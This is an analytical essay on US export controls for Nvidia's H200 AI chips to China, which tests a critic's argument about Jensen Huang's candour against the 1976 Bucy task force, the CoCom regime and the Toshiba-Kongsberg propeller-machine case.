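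According to Overly (1985), in *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, Congress expressly adopted Bucy's recommendation to regulate technology rather than end products. But Overly adds that the Act's national security standard differed little from that of the 1969 law it replaced, apart from closer scrutiny of technology exports. Barry's claim that Congress "substantially enacted" the report fairly describes the Act's philosophy but overstates how much the law changed. Bucy's task force had also recommended a list of critical technologies, wanting the government to concentrate on a few important ones. The Defense Department compiled the list, but it covered a wide range of items, some of which had no military significance.

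### An AI chip by Bucy's rules

Barry doesn't discuss what Bucy's findings imply for Nvidia, and some of them favour Huang. An H200 is a finished product, and selling one to a Chinese company doesn't teach China's chipmakers how to make one. On the task force's main principle, selling an H200 therefore matters less than selling a machine that prints or inspects chips.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about policy in 2026. It says the argument over Huang's sales had drawn attention away from chipmaking tools, and that the Trump administration had done almost nothing to close loopholes in the controls on them. It argues that Chinese factories could not make even the modest number of AI chips they make now without foreign tools that Washington could control. The MATCH Act, a bill, would apply the tool controls to all of China instead of to named companies. It would also address the servicing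 of machines already installed there and set allies a deadline to cooperate.

But the task force had a separate test for finished products, which helps Patel's case. It wanted officials to ask "what the product enables the user to do" and to give less weight to technical specifications or the buyer's stated purpose. An H200 enables its user to train and run AI models, including dangerous ones. It is more like a machine tool than a consumer product, because a lab uses it to make something else.

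Whether Nvidia's chips would count as keystone equipment depends on what the buyer already has. Huang says China has electricity, empty data centres and half of the world's AI researchers, which would make good chips the main thing it lacks. But if Huawei could supply enough of them, Nvidia's would not be unique. The result of Bucy's test therefore depends on the shortage of Chinese-made memory and chips, on which Patel had the stronger argument.

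The Defense Science Board also distinguished between exports that would give the buyer a small improvement, which the government could approve, and those that would give it a leap, which the government should refuse. Huang could have used this distinction to defend selling older generations. The H200 is better than Huawei's best chips but comparable to them, while Blackwell and Vera Rubin are far ahead, and BIS's January 2026 rule set its limit at about the same point. However, Bucy's group was considering quality, and with AI chips quantity can matter as much, because enough H200s can do the work of a smaller number of Blackwells.

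Bucy's task force warned that widespread use of American computers, even for commercial purposes, would give the Soviet Union experience with advanced software and a supply of trained programmers, who could then turn to strategic work. Huang counts it as an American gain when Chinese developers learn to program in CUDA, but the task force would have seen that at least partly as a loss.

The task force was also sceptical of sellers. In the 1970s, an American company that exported a large computer to a communist country sometimes had to keep its own staff on site and submit a detailed monthly account of how the customer used the machine. The task force thought such safeguards could not reliably detect misuse, and that a seller had too great a conflict of interest to report its own customer. Barry wants to rebuild export policy around what sellers disclose, but the report he takes as his model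 warns against relying on one kind of disclosure. The two positions are compatible if executives only have to explain what a type of product can do, but much harder to reconcile if they have to inform on a paying customer.

### CoCom and the propeller machines

Barry's second precedent concerns America's allies. In 1949, Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. Members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, and each government enforced the restrictions under its own laws. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and could not punish a member that ignored the restrictions.

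Barry believes that CoCom's success depended on whether executives in allied countries felt a debt to the system. Governments play a larger part in the historical sources. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions for Soviet sales, according to the National Academies. President Reagan then got them to hold a ministerial-level meeting in January 1982, the first in 25 years. Governments also undermined the system. Wrubel writes that an American company, Cyril Bath, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. France had already allowed exports of comparable machines without consulting CoCom. CoCom refused the American sale because France would not admit this.

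Bucy's task force did not find that executives felt much obligation to the public either. In three of the four industries it studied, some companies had been selling know-how that their competitors kept secret. The sellers seemed to want cash or exclusive access to markets that communist governments controlled.

The failure Barry has in mind began when the Soviet Union learned from John Walker, whose spy ring sold US Navy secrets to the KGB, that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. It then looked for machines that could cut smoother propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, agreed to supply the computers that would guide the machines.

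CoCom's rules barred members from selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could move in three or more independent directions, or axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four machines with nine axes. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The company told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had two axes and would help a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad, but the Soviets installed them at a shipyard. Toshiba Machine later sold four more, with five axes each, and disguised them as drilling machines.

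Barry writes that the law compelled neither Bucy's openness nor Toshiba's failure, and that "Both were choices." That is wrong about Toshiba. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both needed export licences, and both got them by lying. The Japanese authorities arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, and Norway charged the manager of Kongsberg's trading company with giving false information. An investigation that Toshiba commissioned found that a small group of senior people at the subsidiary had arranged the false reports, and that employees filed more once the government began asking questions. The companies broke a legal duty to tell the truth, whereas Barry is arguing for a voluntary duty to speak up.

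The case does support his first premise, that officials depend on what makers tell them. According to Wrubel, none of the ministry's inspectors questioned the licence, and nobody noticed that Toshiba Machine shipped a different model from the one on the permit. But Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that a ministry official had written the company a memo on how to evade CoCom's rules. If those reports are right, part of the government already knew enough and chose to help the seller.

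For Nvidia, the Toshiba propeller machine case is more relevant to smuggled chips than to licensed H200 sales. It shows why officials should test what a company ships, as the January rule requires for H200s, and find out who is really buying. It offers little guidance on an honestly documented, licensed sale to a Chinese cloud company, which raises a different problem.

### The thirty-billion-dollar estimate

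Barry reports congressional estimates of up to $30 billion for the US Navy to restore its advantage over quieter Soviet submarines. The figure is real, but Wrubel traces it to the Pentagon, where an official said new anti-submarine work would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years, or between $1.25 billion and $2 billion a year. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) likewise attributed a figure of about $30 billion to the United States and noted that it was seeking damages from Japan and Norway. Seeking damages gave the US government a reason to choose a high number.

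Another estimate was that modifying American detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion. King's College London found claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion and concluded that the real cost was hard to determine. Japan disputed the American view of the damage, The Christian Science Monitor reported that July in *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*.

It is mainly hard to tell how much of the Soviet improvement came from the machines. Soviet engineers had made their own advances, and they had learned from Walker's secrets which problem to solve. Toshiba also said its workers had seen similar French machines when they installed its equipment in 1983. American officials answered that the submarines had become quiet only after the Toshiba machines arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The timing supports the officials' view, but it doesn't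 prove that the machines caused all of the improvement. The United States was also already spending billions of dollars a year on submarines and ways to find them.

Patel and Huang also disagreed about how much one sale adds to what an adversary already has. Toshiba's defence in 1987, like Huang's in 2026, amounted to saying that the buyer had the capability anyway. American officials replied to Toshiba that the older French machines had not been good enough.

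Even the lowest damage estimate, $1 billion, supports a premise of Barry's argument. The eight machines sold for about $28 million, so the damage would have cost the United States about 35 times what the buyer paid, and Toshiba Machine had no commercial reason to take that cost into account.

### Barry's account and the transcript

Barry quotes Huang's words almost exactly, but he changes what several of them were about.

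Barry presents "loser premise" as Huang's reply to a question about the risks of advanced computing power, but Huang was talking about market share. Barry later sums up the interview by saying Huang told Patel that the question rested on a premise he could not acknowledge. This comes from the same passage, where Huang said he couldn't acknowledge "Conceding a marketplace based on the premise you described". Barry has therefore used one remark about market share twice as evidence that Huang refused to discuss danger.

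Barry also misreports the question that prompted Huang's comment about "fairly mundane capacity." Huang made the comment at the start of his answer to Patel's first question about China, which concerned Chinese access to AI chips in general and did not mention Huawei. Barry writes that Patel was pressing Huang on whether a Mythos-class model trained on Huawei's technology would threaten American security, which Patel never asked. The error makes Huang appear to dodge a sharper question than the one he heard.

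According to Barry, Huang said three times, "it's not good. So let's not let it happen." Huang did say "It's not good" three times, but he said "let's not let it happen" only once. Barry is close to accurate about the word "childish." Huang applied it to the view that giving China any computing power at all would mean losing everything. He attributed that view to Patel, who immediately denied holding it.

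In places Barry also adds to what Huang said. He says Huang described how American telecommunications companies dominated in the 1990s and lost their position by the mid-2000s through a series of small concessions. Huang gave no dates and mentioned no concessions, and he blamed the loss on policies like those Patel was defending.

Oddly, the essay leaves out two remarks by Huang that would each have supported Barry's complaint better than the ones he chose. Barry describes "It's not good" as the closest Huang came to acknowledging that his chips might train dangerous models, but Huang went further when he said "So what?" about sending China computing power and "no guarantee either way" about preventing attacks.

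### The interviews in which nobody asked

Barry writes that Huang "has stopped" performing the transmission function, which implies that he once did. ChinaTalk offers another explanation for the lack of public answers. It counts more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer on which Huang had appeared since the October 2022 export controls, and says almost none of them really raised chips or China.

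ChinaTalk is hardest on John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who runs the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Hamre interviewed Huang without asking a direct question about export controls, and spent part of the interview joking about his own brain scan. Lex Fridman's only question about China was how the country had built so many excellent technology companies. Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked about chip exports, but ChinaTalk thought he mostly expressed agreement with Huang.

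Huang's answer to the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria is better evidence for Barry's thesis than most of what he told Patel. He said that the Chinese "don't need Nvidia's chips or American tech stacks" to build their military. ChinaTalk objects that Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, can find the Chinese army's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware with an internet search. Both claims can be true, because an army can buy what it doesn't strictly need. But if Huang knew about the purchases and wanted the government to understand his product, he would have mentioned them.

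However, Huang did agree to talk to Patel, who was known for his preparation. When Patel offered to leave the subject of China, Huang replied, "You don't have to move on. I'm enjoying it." An executive who meant to stay silent could have accepted the offer. Barry describes Patel as visibly worn down by the end, but Huang apparently was not.

The interviewers' failure doesn't excuse Huang on Barry's terms, since someone with a duty of candour should volunteer what he knows. But it does weaken the idea that an old habit of candour had recently broken down. ChinaTalk suggests that Huang never had the habit. He spent decades selling chips to gamers and later to bitcoin miners, and for most of that time he had little reason to deal with Washington. Bucy's task force drew its aircraft panel from companies such as Lockheed, Northrop and General Dynamics, which sold warplanes to the Pentagon, so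 talking frankly to the Defense Department was part of keeping a customer happy. Nvidia, by contrast, gets about 60% of its revenue from five cloud companies.

### Silence in public and silence towards government

Huang's refusal on a podcast is weak evidence of what Nvidia tells officials. Nvidia has to describe its chips, its buyers and their customers when it applies for a licence to sell H200s to China, and its executives may tell the government more in private. Barry offers no evidence about whether they do. He wants candour because the government needs to know what industry knows, and a confidential briefing would serve that purpose. It might even work better than a podcast, where Huang was also speaking to his shareholders, President Trump and the Chinese government.

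Making claims in public is still useful, though, because competitors and independent researchers can check them. Independent estimates of Huawei's output, for instance, were well below the "millions" of chips that Huang claimed. Officials who heard the same number in a private meeting might have believed it.

Those remarks also make it hard to say that Huang told the country nothing. He said on the record that Chinese 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper" and that China had passed the threshold for a model like Mythos. Barry wants executives to provide this kind of judgement about what a technology gives an adversary. But Huang exaggerated some of his judgements and would not follow them through to what additional chips would do. Barry treats this as silence, but a forum that only requires executives to speak would not make their testimony reliable.

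The interview has since become less important as evidence. On 1 December, two days before Banks questioned him in the Senate, Huang told two House committees that he was unfamiliar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and deferred to the government on them. That is much closer to the failure Barry described, because part of the government had asked Huang directly.

Barry mentions one fact in Nvidia's favour, its membership of Project Glasswing. He concludes from it that Nvidia has accepted, as a company, that models like Mythos call for a coordinated defence, and he contrasts this with Huang's answers. Membership is a form of care, since it shows that Nvidia took the danger seriously and may have helped to fix flaws in the company's own software. It hardly counts as candour, because officials learn nothing from it about how much an H200 would help a Chinese lab to build such a model.

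Barry is inconsistent here. He counts Anthropic's and OpenAI's willingness to admit that their products carry serious risks as an example of the transmission function. Nvidia should also get some credit for Glasswing under that looser standard. OpenAI should get very little credit for its Pentagon contract under the stricter standard, which requires a company to tell the government what its products do in an adversary's hands.

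### The proposed task force

Barry proposes a new version of Bucy's task force. In January 2026, the Defense Department merged the Defense Science Board with another advisory group to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. Barry wants that board to bring executives from chip companies and AI labs together with defence and intelligence officials, in public. Their conclusions would guide export rules and industrial policy. He insists that he is not arguing for heavier regulation of Nvidia.

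He also wants allied companies to take part, naming ASML, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. He would offer them preferential access to American computing power and capital markets and a say in the rules, while keeping the Foreign Direct Product Rule as a threat. Washington uses that rule to extend its controls to goods made abroad with American technology. This part of the plan follows Bucy's findings more closely than anything in Barry's criticism of Huang, because ASML's machines are clearly keystone equipment.

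There is a good reason to bring chip companies and AI labs together, although Barry doesn't spell it out. To judge whether a sale would bring a dangerous model closer, officials need to know how much computing power such a model takes and how much the buyer already has. Anthropic knows how much Mythos Preview took but hasn't published the figure, and Nvidia knows a good deal about what buyers have, at least in its own chips. Neither company could have settled the question alone, and Patel and Huang argued about it for more than half an hour without either number.

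Those numbers are also commercial secrets, so a public hearing is a poor place to ask for them. Bucy's panels submitted their own detailed reports before the task force published its general findings. A similar arrangement would suit AI better than Barry's idea of having executives and officials face each other in public throughout.

The plan's main weakness is that it has no way to make anyone talk. Barry writes that the task force would compel candour, but he names no power an advisory board could use to make an executive attend or answer. Bucy took part willingly. About a week after the essay appeared, Nvidia declined an invitation from the Senate Banking Committee, which suggests that an advisory board would also have had trouble. BIS has more leverage because it can refuse a licence to a company that won't explain what its product would add to the buyer's capabilities. But refusing licences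 on those grounds would amount to the heavier regulation that Barry says he doesn't want.

Companies' testimony would also reflect their commercial interests. Anthropic supports export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, and Nvidia opposes controls that reduce its sales. Officials would need their own technical experts to weigh each company's testimony against its interests. The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon in 1976 that the department had too few technical people working on export controls.

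It is unclear whether the new board ever took up Barry's proposal. He had also complained about the oversight of models. On 21 May, the White House postponed an executive order that would have set up a federal review of the most advanced models before their release. The president was concerned that it "could have been a blocker" to American leadership in AI, which Barry thought echoed Huang. In June, the administration issued an order calling for a voluntary framework instead. According to the legal site Lawfare, the framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

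A framework of this kind lets officials learn what a model can do from the company that built it, as Barry wanted, but the company decides whether to take part. The framework also covers only models. Officials could use it to learn how well the next Mythos attacks software, but they would still have to ask Nvidia how much sooner a Chinese lab could build such a model with another hundred thousand H200s.
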